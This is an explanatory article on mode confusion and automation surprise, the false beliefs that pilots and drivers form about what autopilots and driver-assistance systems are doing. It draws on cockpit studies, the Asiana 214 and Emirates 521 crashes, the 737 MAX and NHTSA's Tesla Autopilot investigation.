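# Mode confusion and automation surprise: when operators are wrong about what an automated system is doing

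## What mode confusion and automation surprise are

Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode an automated system is in. An automation surprise happens when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the system, such as a pilot or a driver, and the assistant is the automated system that acts for or alongside that person. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed both ideas in airline cockpits during the 1980s and 1990s, as computers took over more of the flying.

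Mode confusion and automation surprise are easier to explain with a car than with a cockpit. In this example, the car has speed control and steering assistance, which the driver can switch on or off separately. Speed control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front. Steering assistance turns the wheel to keep the car between the lane markings.

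SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering, and at Level 2 (partial driving automation) it controls both while the driver supervises throughout. The level depends on which features are working at the time, so the imaginary car can be at Level 0, 1 or 2 and can change level halfway round a bend.

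A mode is a state of the system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. For example, a car that drifts towards the lane line steers itself back only if steering assistance is on. Modes also change what the controls do. Suppose the "+" button adds 5 km/h to the chosen speed when speed control is active, but restores the last stored speed when it is on standby. A driver brakes to 70 km/h for roadworks, not realising that braking has put speed control on standby. She presses "+" to get 75, and the car accelerates towards the stored 110.

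That is a mode error, an input that is right for one mode but given in another. It requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same input has different effects in different modes. If the "+" button had always added 5 km/h, the driver's false belief would have done no harm. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, insist that such an error is neither simply human error nor simply machine failure.

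She went wrong because she was relying on a mental model, the picture of the system she uses to predict what it will do. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, say that anyone who supervises automation needs two such models, one of the process under control (for a driver, the car, the road and the traffic) and one of the automation itself. Either model may be incorrect or incomplete from the start, or may become inaccurate later because poor feedback keeps the operator from updating it. The driver at the roadworks may never have learned that braking puts speed control on standby, or she may have known this and missed the indicator. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which is right so long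 as the model includes the operator's running estimate of the current state as well as her general knowledge.

A mental model can leave out a great deal without being wrong. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, argue that it should, because operators don't need details that make no difference to operating the system. For example, a driver may know nothing about how the car's camera detects lane markings, but her simple model misleads her only when it predicts something the car doesn't do.

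Automation can also change modes without an explicit command from the operator, which Rodriguez and colleagues call an indirect mode change. In the car, steering assistance switches itself off where the paint on the road has worn thin, and a small green icon turns grey. Speed control carries on, so the car feels much as it did before. Rodriguez and colleagues give an aviation example, using a model loosely based on one airliner's flight computer. If the aircraft picks up too much speed during descent, the computer stops the descent and enters a different mode. A speed-limit message appears on one display, but the panel that names the current mode does not change.

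An operator's own action can also set off an indirect mode change. At the roadworks, the driver braked only to slow down, but braking also put the system in standby. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe other triggers in cockpits. Some modes change when the aircraft reaches a target the crew entered earlier, and others change when the system acts to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration.

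### Confusion without surprise, and surprise without confusion

The literature does not always distinguish between the two terms. Rushby and colleagues class mode confusions as one type of automation surprise, which makes sense for engineers searching a design for places where expectation and behaviour could diverge. But the distinction matters to anyone who has to help an operator, because mode confusion is a mistaken belief, automation surprise is an event, and either can occur without the other.

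In the worn paint example, suppose the road is straight when steering assistance switches off. The driver has her hands on the wheel and makes small corrections without thinking, so she doesn't notice. Two kilometres later the markings improve and the assistance comes back on. She believed it was on the whole time, and she will never find out that it wasn't. If the road had bent along that stretch, the same false belief would have led to a surprise.

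Much the same seems to happen in cockpits. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it was supposed to level off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. They add that in most cases such breakdowns have no significant consequences. The number of surprises is therefore a poor measure of the number of confusions, because it leaves out every false belief that nothing happened to expose.

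Now suppose a stone knocks the car's radar out of line, and speed control brakes hard on an empty road. The driver knew which mode was active and what it was for, but she could not have learned about the stone by studying the car beforehand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) report a fatal accident that began with a similar fault. A twin-propeller airliner had a device that was meant to turn the blades of a failed engine edge-on to the air. A hose in its sensing mechanism broke, and the device turned the blades of a healthy engine edge-on.

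Automation can surprise operators even when they fully understand its behaviour. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) reports a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, one of whom described how an aircraft already on its approach can turn back towards the start when the crew programs a new approach. The pilot knew exactly why this happens, but said that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

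It is hard to tell how many surprises come from faults and how many from false beliefs. In the same survey, 180 pilots described their most recent surprise and ticked all the causes that applied. They cited system malfunction in 63% of cases and lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19%. The researchers took the malfunction answers as a sign that pilots had not understood the system, partly because aviation systems are so reliable. That is plausible, but the questionnaire was anonymous, so the answers can't be checked against maintenance records. If the pilots were right, a better mental model would have prevented fewer of these surprises than the researchers suppose.

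According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing is weak. The worn paint example meets all three conditions if the driver does not know that steering assistance depends on lane markings. She gave no command, and her only feedback is a small grey icon.

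### Where the terms come from

In 1980, many engineers hoped to eliminate human error by automating people's tasks. Wiener and Curry, writing that year, doubted that this would work and collected incidents in which automation had introduced errors of its own. In one, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic disengaged so gently that the crew did not react until the aircraft was in a steep spiral. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. Wiener and Curry also asked whether an automatic system should change its configuration and then inform the operator, or wait for the operator to acknowledge the change first, and whether it should give a reason.

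Wiener (1989) later studied crews in the new computerised cockpits. He found them enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided over how automation affected their workload and errors. He often summed up what pilots ask on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods, who quote him, added a fourth question: how in the world did we get into that mode? A version of it became the title of their 1995 article in *Human Factors*, which is the usual reference for the subject.

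Sarter and Woods credit the idea of mode error to the psychologist Donald Norman, who included it in a classification of slips in 1981, and they note that the early work mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors. A word processor does nothing until somebody types, so its user can go wrong only by doing something. Cockpit automation can run for long stretches and change modes by itself, so its operator can also go wrong by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from the single wrong input to what they called mode awareness, the operator's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

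By 1998 Woods and Sarter had added "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" to the list of questions, along with one pilot's complaint that changes creep in unless you stare at the thing. Barshi, Degani and colleagues report in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots in modern cockpits still ask questions of this type. However, pilots ask them once they have noticed something strange, so the questions provide very little evidence about mistaken beliefs that went unnoticed.

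### Five kinds of false belief about an assistant

A driver who asks "What is it doing now?" may have lost track of the mode, or may know the mode but misunderstand it. A better indicator might help the first driver but would not help the second, so it helps to separate the things an operator can be wrong about. The examples all use the imaginary car.

1. Which mode is active. The driver believes that steering assistance is on. It switched itself off when the lane markings wore thin.
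2. What that mode does. The driver knows that speed control is on and expects it to slow the car for a sharp bend. It responds only to the chosen speed and the vehicle in front.
3. What an input will do. The driver presses the brake, meaning to switch off both features and take over. The brake puts speed control on standby and leaves steering assistance on.
4. What the assistant can handle. The driver knows that steering assistance follows the lane, and relies on it round a tight slip road. The motor is too weak to turn the wheel that far.
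5. Who is in control. Both features are on and the driver knows it. She takes the car to be driving and herself to be on call, but the design assumes that she is watching the road the whole time, so nobody is.

Mistakes about what a mode does can look like mistakes about what the assistant can handle. The difference depends on what the feature was designed to do. Speed control was never designed to slow for bends, so a driver who expects it to is mistaken about what the mode does. Steering assistance is designed to follow the lane but stops doing so when a curve gets too tight, so expecting it to follow such a curve is a mistake about what it can handle.

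An operator who is wrong about who is in control may be mistaken about whether a person or the automation is currently moving the controls, or about whose task it is to keep watch. SAE International defines the driver's role by the system's design rather than the driver's behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 speed control is still the driver and is neglecting the job. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, likewise describes the driver as fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2.

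One false belief often produces another. Barshi and colleagues describe a case from the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner involved in crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Several automatic systems on the aircraft could push its nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pulling back on the control column stopped the movement if the autopilot was causing it, but not if the cause was MCAS, software new to this version of the aircraft. A pilot who could not tell which system was acting therefore could not tell what his own input would do. The behaviour would have looked random to him, even though the designers could predict it completely.

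The pilots' questions are mostly about the modes, behaviour and inputs on the list, and hardly ever about what the automation can handle or who is supposed to be monitoring. That may be because operators who overestimate the automation see nothing odd, and so have no reason to ask, until it reaches its limits. A driver who overestimates her steering assistance, for example, may not notice a problem until she reaches the slip road.

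All five kinds differ from a false belief about the outside world, because the assistant's own behaviour helps determine whether they are true. If the driver thinks an icy road is dry, software cannot make her right. If she wrongly thinks that speed control slows down for bends, she can learn that it does not, or speed control can slow down for the bend, which makes her belief true on that occasion. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) treats a mismatch between system and mental model as a reason to consider changing either the design or the training. Software cannot make every such belief true, since it cannot strengthen a weak steering motor. Shaping a machine's behaviour to match what people already know also carries risks. MCAS was an attempt to make the 737 MAX pitch and feel like the previous 737, and the crew of the first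 MAX to crash did not know that it was there.

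## What pilots get wrong about their autopilots

An airliner's recorders store which modes were active, how the controls moved, where the aircraft went and what the pilots said to each other, but investigators have to infer what the pilots believed. One way is to look for a belief that would make a baffling action sensible. Dekker (2002) sets out a method along these lines for showing how people's actions and assessments made sense to them at the time.

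The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 in France shows the limits of inferring what a crew believed. The aircraft was approaching its airport on autopilot when it descended much too fast and hit a mountain. The pilots set the descent with a knob that controlled either angle or vertical speed, depending on the mode, so nearly the same digits could mean 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites the accident report, which blamed the descent on an unintentional command by a crew who believed they had selected a different vertical mode. That is reasonable, because 3.3 degrees is an ordinary approach angle and no crew would choose 3,300 feet per minute there. But both pilots died, and a crew who knew the mode and dialled the wrong number would have left much the same recording.

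In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator using the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to sink rapidly. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this until they were well off the proper path. The pilots almost certainly believed they were in the angle mode, since they had asked for it. But the experiment measured how well they noticed a wrong mode, so it provides little evidence of how well they understood either mode.

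### What pilots knew about the flight management system

Sarter and Woods directly tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and can fly it through the autopilot and the autothrottle (the system that sets engine thrust automatically). Fourteen of the pilots already flew the Boeing 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator, with an instructor in the other seat. The researchers designed the flight around situations in which they expected trouble, and they asked the pilots questions during quiet stretches.

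Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They had more trouble with unusual situations. The best example is a question they answered just before takeoff about how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on.

On this aircraft the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power and controls them until 64 knots. After that, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who pulls them back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had left it out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who gave the right answer, one thought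 the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he skipped it.

These pilots described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one. In a real one, they might have felt the levers moving and held on to them. So the result shows a large gap in what the pilots knew, but not how many would have failed to stop.

Other answers showed similar gaps:

- Five pilots could name both of the main mode indications they should expect during the takeoff roll, and only one could predict the whole sequence.
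- Five knew the height below which go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away, becomes available.
- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Another seven offered a method that works along with at least one that doesn't.

The approach mode matters because a controller may order an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, and a pilot who first tries the wrong method loses time.

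Experience helped with some mistakes. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five experienced pilots and three trainees engaged the approach mode without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can fly for years without finding such gaps in their knowledge, because they stick to a few methods they know well and rarely meet the situations that would expose the gaps.

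Three of the 20 pilots understood how the autothrottle changes modes during takeoff, and would probably have passed a written exam on it, but they failed to apply this knowledge to the aborted takeoff.

Mode errors and surprises still occurred with newer automation when Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most highly automated airliners. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's automation acted more independently and its parts were more tightly linked. If so, giving automation more autonomy may reduce how often pilots make wrong inputs but increase how often they fail to make necessary ones.

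### Looking at the mode and missing its meaning

Airliners of this generation show the active modes as a row of abbreviations on the main flight display. When a mode changes, a box appears briefly around the new label. According to Boeing research cited by Rosenkrans, pilots still miss 30 to 40% of these changes. The figure doesn't distinguish between pilots who didn't look at the label and those who looked but didn't take it in.

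In an experiment published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eye movements during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the researchers changed the runway, altered altitude restrictions and sometimes put a false mode label on the display. Afterward, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

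Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes one event in which researchers put the cruising aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT. VNAV, short for vertical navigation, manages climbs and descents. In VNAV ALT, the aircraft holds its altitude and will not start down at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before reaching that point. Nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing, and the other seven apparently didn't look at it. Many of those who missed the descent could not understand why the aircraft had stayed level.

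In nine of the 16 failures, the pilot had looked at the correct information. A brighter label might have helped the other seven pilots, but it probably wouldn't have helped these nine. They may not have known what VNAV ALT would do, or they may have been looking at the label while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds wander during long spells of monitoring, and that people can look straight at something unexpected and fail to see it. Eye tracking alone can't separate these possibilities, so the knowledge test was a useful addition.

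The study also found that pilots checked basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often didn't confirm that a mode they had selected by hand had engaged.

### Why the aircraft gives the mistake away

Woods and Sarter found that pilots usually discover a wrong belief from the aircraft's behaviour, which makes sense if they mostly watch what the aircraft is doing. But two modes can produce identical behaviour for a long time. In the 747 experiment, an aircraft in VNAV ALT cruised just as it would have in the correct mode. Pilots could detect the difference before the descent point only from the mode label, and after that point the aircraft was already too high.

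In incident reports, crews often discover late that the automation isn't doing what they expected. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) found 234 automation surprises in the reports that US airline crews filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. In 149 of them (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Only ten were simply unexpected mode changes.

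Sometimes even the aircraft's behaviour did not alert the crew. Air traffic controllers detected 20% of all the surprises before the pilots or at the same time, and were the first to notice in 63% of the cases where the aircraft had strayed off course. Rosenkrans quotes a 2007 report of one such case, in which a Boeing 737 was turning on to an assigned heading when it flew through another aircraft's wake. The jolt switched the automation out of the mode that follows the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller gave them a corrective heading.

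These percentages are biased because crews choose whether to file a report, and a pilot whom a controller has just corrected has more reason to file than one who fixed the problem unobserved. The 64% covers only reported surprises, so the true share of late discoveries could be higher or lower.

About 55% of the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when the aircraft is descending and instructions come quickly. Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of these it was a pilot's action. In about half of the 140, the pilot had been trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Many of these mistakes therefore began while pilots were reprogramming the automation in a hurry.

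Sarter and Woods noticed another weakness in the displays. During the final descent of their simulated flight, they cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft to the runway. The only sign on the main flight display was that certain symbols disappeared. A warning flag appeared only on a separate standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking directly at the main display. A missing symbol is a poor warning because the pilot has to remember what should be there.

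### Asiana 214: the autothrottle that was on but not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit the sea wall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777 and training under an instructor. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2014.

The aircraft was on a visual approach and too high about five nautical miles out. To descend faster, the captain selected flight level change, a mode that makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude the crew has set. The crew had already set the altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing, which was above them, so the aircraft began to climb and the autothrottle added power.

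The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In this mode, that action switched the autothrottle to HOLD. An autothrottle in HOLD is still on, but it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. He then lowered the nose. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

The captain, who survived, told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The Safety Board concluded that he had an inaccurate understanding of how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. The mistake was easy to make because the 777's autothrottle controls speed in most situations, and in some it switches itself on if the aircraft gets too slow, but HOLD mode was an exception.

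The crew had several cues. The display showed HOLD, the levers stayed at idle, and the speed was falling. At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. But its speed had just reached 137 knots, the correct approach speed. A pilot who glanced at the speed then and assumed the autothrottle was holding it would have been reassured.

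The speed kept falling. At about 200 feet, with roughly 16 seconds left, the crew realised they were low and slow. They began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

The problem was more than a gap in knowledge. The Safety Board also found that the crew had not monitored their speed adequately, and gave fatigue, workload, expectation and reliance on automation as reasons. The false belief and the poor monitoring were connected, because a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it, and checking it was the best way to discover the mistake.

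### Emirates 521: the switch that did nothing

Three years later, on 3 August 2016, a different autothrottle problem destroyed another Boeing 777. Emirates flight 521 was landing at Dubai in shifting winds and floated a long way down the runway. An automatic voice warned of a long landing, and the captain decided to go around. All 300 people on board escaped, but a firefighter died. This account follows the 2020 final report by the United Arab Emirates' General Civil Aviation Authority.

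To go around in a 777, the pilot presses a switch on the thrust levers, and the autothrottle pushes them forward to climb power. The captain pressed it and raised the nose, but the wheels had already touched the runway, which disables the switch, so the levers stayed at idle. The aircraft had enough speed to lift off again and climbed to about 85 feet, and the crew raised the landing gear as they would in a normal go-around.

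Investigators found that neither pilot knew the autothrottle had not responded. No alarm indicated that the switch was disabled. They could have noticed that the levers had not moved, the mode label had not changed and the engines were not speeding up. The go-around procedure also required them to verify the thrust, but they missed that step. A controller was giving them instructions at the time. About 12 seconds after pressing the switch, the captain pushed the levers forward by hand. The aircraft hit the runway three seconds later, before the engines could produce enough thrust.

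The captain was wrong about what pressing the switch would do, but he may have known that it doesn't work on the ground and not realised that he was on the ground. In that case, his mistake about the automation came from a mistake about the outside world, and teaching him more about the switch would not have prevented it. An alert telling him that the switch hadn't worked would have helped whether he misunderstood the switch or didn't realise he was on the ground.

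The San Francisco crew also had more time than the Dubai crew. Their autothrottle was in HOLD for more than a minute before impact, whereas at Dubai about 15 seconds passed between pressing the switch and hitting the runway.

### How often pilots are surprised

Accidents like these are rare, but milder confusion seems to be a normal part of the job. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* cites Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, who reported an average of two mode confusion events a year. The biggest source was vertical navigation, the function that caught out so many pilots in the 747 experiment. Two a year is probably an underestimate, since pilots can't report confusion they never noticed.

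After a two-year review in the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that highly automated aircraft often surprised pilots and sometimes left them dangerously confused, as the journalist David Learmount reported. A joint working group of government and industry returned to the subject in 2006 and published its findings in 2013. It found automation surprise in 23% of accidents and 45% of incidents, figures that Avi-Go repeats. The group examined only a few dozen accidents and major incidents, all of which it chose because something had gone wrong. The percentages therefore show that surprise is common when flights go badly, but they don't show how often it occurs on an ordinary flight.

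### Does "lost mode awareness" explain anything?

Accident reports often say that a crew lost awareness of the mode. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that explanations like this can be empty. Their main example is complacency, the idea that pilots stop checking automation because they trust it too much. They object that such a term replaces one label with another without breaking it down into anything measurable, that no evidence could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

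"Loss of mode awareness" can be a circular explanation. Suppose an investigator finds that an aircraft was in the wrong mode and the crew did nothing, and concludes that they had lost mode awareness. If his only evidence is that they did nothing, he has named what happened without explaining it.

Hindsight makes the circular reasoning harder to spot. Woods and Sarter describe reviewers who know the outcome asking how a crew could have missed the critical information. The word HOLD on the display at San Francisco seems obvious to us because we know what happened next. For the crew, it was one small label among many at a busy moment, and they had no particular reason to single it out.

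Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, citing a large body of experiments to defend the concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. If they are right, the claim that a pilot has lost awareness can turn out to be false, because a pilot might know exactly what is happening and still fly badly.

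The strength of the objection depends on the evidence behind each claim. It is strong against an accident report that infers the crew's state of mind from the crash alone. It is much weaker against the 747 experiment, where the researchers recorded what pilots looked at separately from what they did. The Asiana finding falls in between because it rests partly on interviews with the captain, which are independent of the crash but were given after he knew how the flight had ended.

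Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. This works well for counting failures but is less useful to a designer deciding how to prevent them, because two pilots who make the same error may need different help.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later broadened the criticism. They object to treating people as unreliable parts of a machine, and argue that most systems work only because people adapt to make up for flaws in the design. Woods and Sarter had heard much the same from airlines, where pilots and training departments worked around awkward automation with private tricks, cautionary notes and rules against using certain features. Accident records therefore need careful reading, because they contain the cases where those adaptations failed but few of the many where they worked.

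### Telling a false belief from inattention

Measuring several things at once can break the circle. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots do, what they say aloud and what they know about the system. Researchers can also blank the display for a moment and ask for a current value. Applied to a mode label, these measures should give different results depending on what went wrong:

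| What went wrong | Looked at the label? | Can name the active mode? | Knows what that mode does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | No | No | Yes |
| Looked but did not take it in | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misunderstood the mode | Yes | Yes | No |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. A pilot may notice a change only in peripheral vision, or have two of these problems at once. Questioning pilots can also give misleading results, because a pilot who expects questions about the mode will look at it more often, and one questioned after the flight may have forgotten what he knew at the time. If a pilot corrects the mode before anything goes wrong, he has very likely noticed and understood it. Inaction is less informative because it can occur in all three rows of the table.

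The clearest evidence that pilots misunderstand their autopilots comes from testing them when there is nothing they could fail to notice. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprises, with no aircraft to fly or display to watch, and asked what had caused each one. They analysed answers from 178 pilots, all of whom gave explanations for one of the five scenarios. Half of the pilots gave explanations for any given one of the other four.

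The easiest case involved an aircraft that turned too late and flew through the radio beam it was supposed to follow to the runway, and 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations for it. A human pilot can make the same mistake by approaching the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle, so the autopilot's behaviour is familiar.

Only 49% managed this for a scenario in which a climbing aircraft did not follow a new, lower altitude setting. The autopilot had already begun levelling off at the old altitude, and in that mode it did not respond to new inputs, which has no equivalent in manual flying. Only 21% managed it for the hardest scenario, in which an aircraft failed to meet altitude restrictions during a correctly programmed descent. To explain that failure, pilots had to understand calculations that the flight computer does not show them.

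The scenarios did not necessarily match the pilots' current aircraft, so some pilots may have been explaining equipment they didn't fly. But inattention can't account for these results, and more flying doesn't seem to improve them, since rank, hours and years of experience did not predict how well pilots did. Captains rated flight management systems as more understandable than first officers did, but they were no better at explaining them.

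## What drivers get wrong about driver assistance

Drivers get far less training in their automation than pilots do, and much of what investigators know about drivers' mistakes comes from crashes. The most useful collection of crashes involves Tesla's Autopilot, which NHTSA investigated from 2021 to 2024. Autopilot is partial driving automation because it combines speed control (Traffic-Aware Cruise Control) with steering assistance (Autosteer).

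NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set 489 of them aside because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was irrelevant for some other reason. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | A false belief that would explain it |
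|---|---|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 | 13 | The car will deal with whatever is ahead, or watching the road is not my job |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 | Autopilot can hold the lane on this surface |
| The driver's own steering switched off Autosteer, and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 | Autosteer is still on |

NHTSA worked mainly from videos, vehicle data and Tesla's descriptions of the crashes, so the beliefs are inferences from how the drivers behaved.

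### Switching off the steering by steering

A Tesla driver can override Autosteer by turning the wheel. If she turns it with more than a set amount of force, Autosteer switches off but speed control stays on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two ways this led to a crash. Some drivers exceeded the threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. Others steered intermittently, enough to change the car's direction, and the car usually ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first.

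This is an indirect mode change, like the one the driver at the roadworks caused by braking. The Tesla driver meant to make a small correction, but she also turned off the steering assistance. Because the car holds its speed, Autopilot may still seem to be on.

She has very little time to find out that it isn't. NHTSA analysed 55 of the 111 crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the override, whereas the crew of Asiana 214 had more than a minute. A car at 70 mph covers about 150 metres in five seconds.

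Autopilot's design made the mistake easier to make. When NHTSA tested it, the steering resisted drivers who tried to adjust it by hand, and their attempts switched Autosteer off. A driver who wants to leave more room for a lorry in the next lane has to push against that resistance, and a push strong enough to move the car can also switch Autosteer off.

The rival systems that NHTSA tested instead suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. A driver who nudges the wheel in one of these cars and assumes that steering assistance is still on is wrong only briefly, until it resumes.

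That is a good argument for the rival design, but it is based on how the systems work, not on crash data. NHTSA did not publish a count of similar crashes in rival cars. Automatic resumption also adds a mode change that the driver did not command, and she could be surprised if the lane markings had faded by the time she let go of the wheel. NHTSA made a different criticism of Tesla's design, saying that it can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, presumably because they learn to leave the wheel alone.

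### How many of the 111 were mode confusion?

Mode confusion would explain all 111 crashes in which NHTSA wrote that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer", but it probably didn't cause all of them. Deactivating Autosteer inadvertently is different from doing so unknowingly. A driver whose knee knocks the wheel may cancel Autosteer by accident, but if she notices at once, she has no false belief about the mode. She might still crash because she can't regain control in time. A driver absorbed in her phone may have no belief about the mode at all. NHTSA named drivers' disengagement from driving, coupled with Autopilot's design, as the key contributor to these crashes.

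The evidence is also weaker for the 56 crashes that NHTSA did not analyse in detail. NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts of these crashes and had videos and data logs for only some of them.

No one outside Tesla knows how often such crashes happen per mile, and Tesla learns of only some of them. Its cars report a crash only if they have a mobile connection and a working antenna, and for the most part only if the crash sets off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18% of police-recorded crashes in the US. Even a complete count would not show how risky it is to override Autosteer, because drivers also turn the wheel to take over on purpose, and nobody has published how often they do so safely.

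Crash counts are an even worse way to compare manufacturers. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines the reports that carmakers must send NHTSA about crashes involving partial automation. Tesla submitted 2,439 of them, about 85% of the total since July 2021. But 83% of Tesla's reports came from data its cars had transmitted, while Ford, which had submitted 35 reports, learned of one fatal crash from an owners' forum. Many crashes in other makes probably go unreported.

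### What the recall changed

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 (recall 23V-838) and fixed them with a wireless software update. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) names the risk that drivers may "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". The changes it lists include more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn Autosteer on and off, extra checks on the driver's attention, and suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention to the road.

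Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. It said it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, and described the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent "driver misuse". Misuse is the right word for watching a film on the motorway, but not for trying to supervise the car without knowing that half of the automation has switched off.

One change dealt directly with mode confusion. Drivers could already engage Autopilot by pulling a stalk twice, and the update added the option of a single pull. NHTSA explained in a May 2024 letter to Tesla that when the single-pull option is selected, a steering override cancels speed control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows down more noticeably.

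Cancelling both features is sensible because a driver is likely to feel her car slowing even if she misses an icon. It also leaves her with a simpler rule to remember. But a car slowing on a busy road may surprise her or the driver behind.

The weakness is that drivers have to select the single pull, which CBT News reported is not the default setting, although they can change the setting while driving. The change was meant to protect drivers who don't know that steering can leave speed control running, but without knowing this, they have no reason to select it.

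NHTSA had similar doubts. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, it opened a follow-up, RQ24009, to find out whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) gives three main reasons: crashes in cars that already had the update, the results of the agency's preliminary tests, and a remedy that was partly optional and easy to reverse. It lists 20 crashes in updated cars but does not say how many involved a steering override.

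The published test results concern inattention rather than mode confusion. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA covered the driver-monitoring camera and could not find a difference between when warnings began before the update and when they began after it. That is a reason to doubt the new attention checks, but it has no bearing on the single pull.

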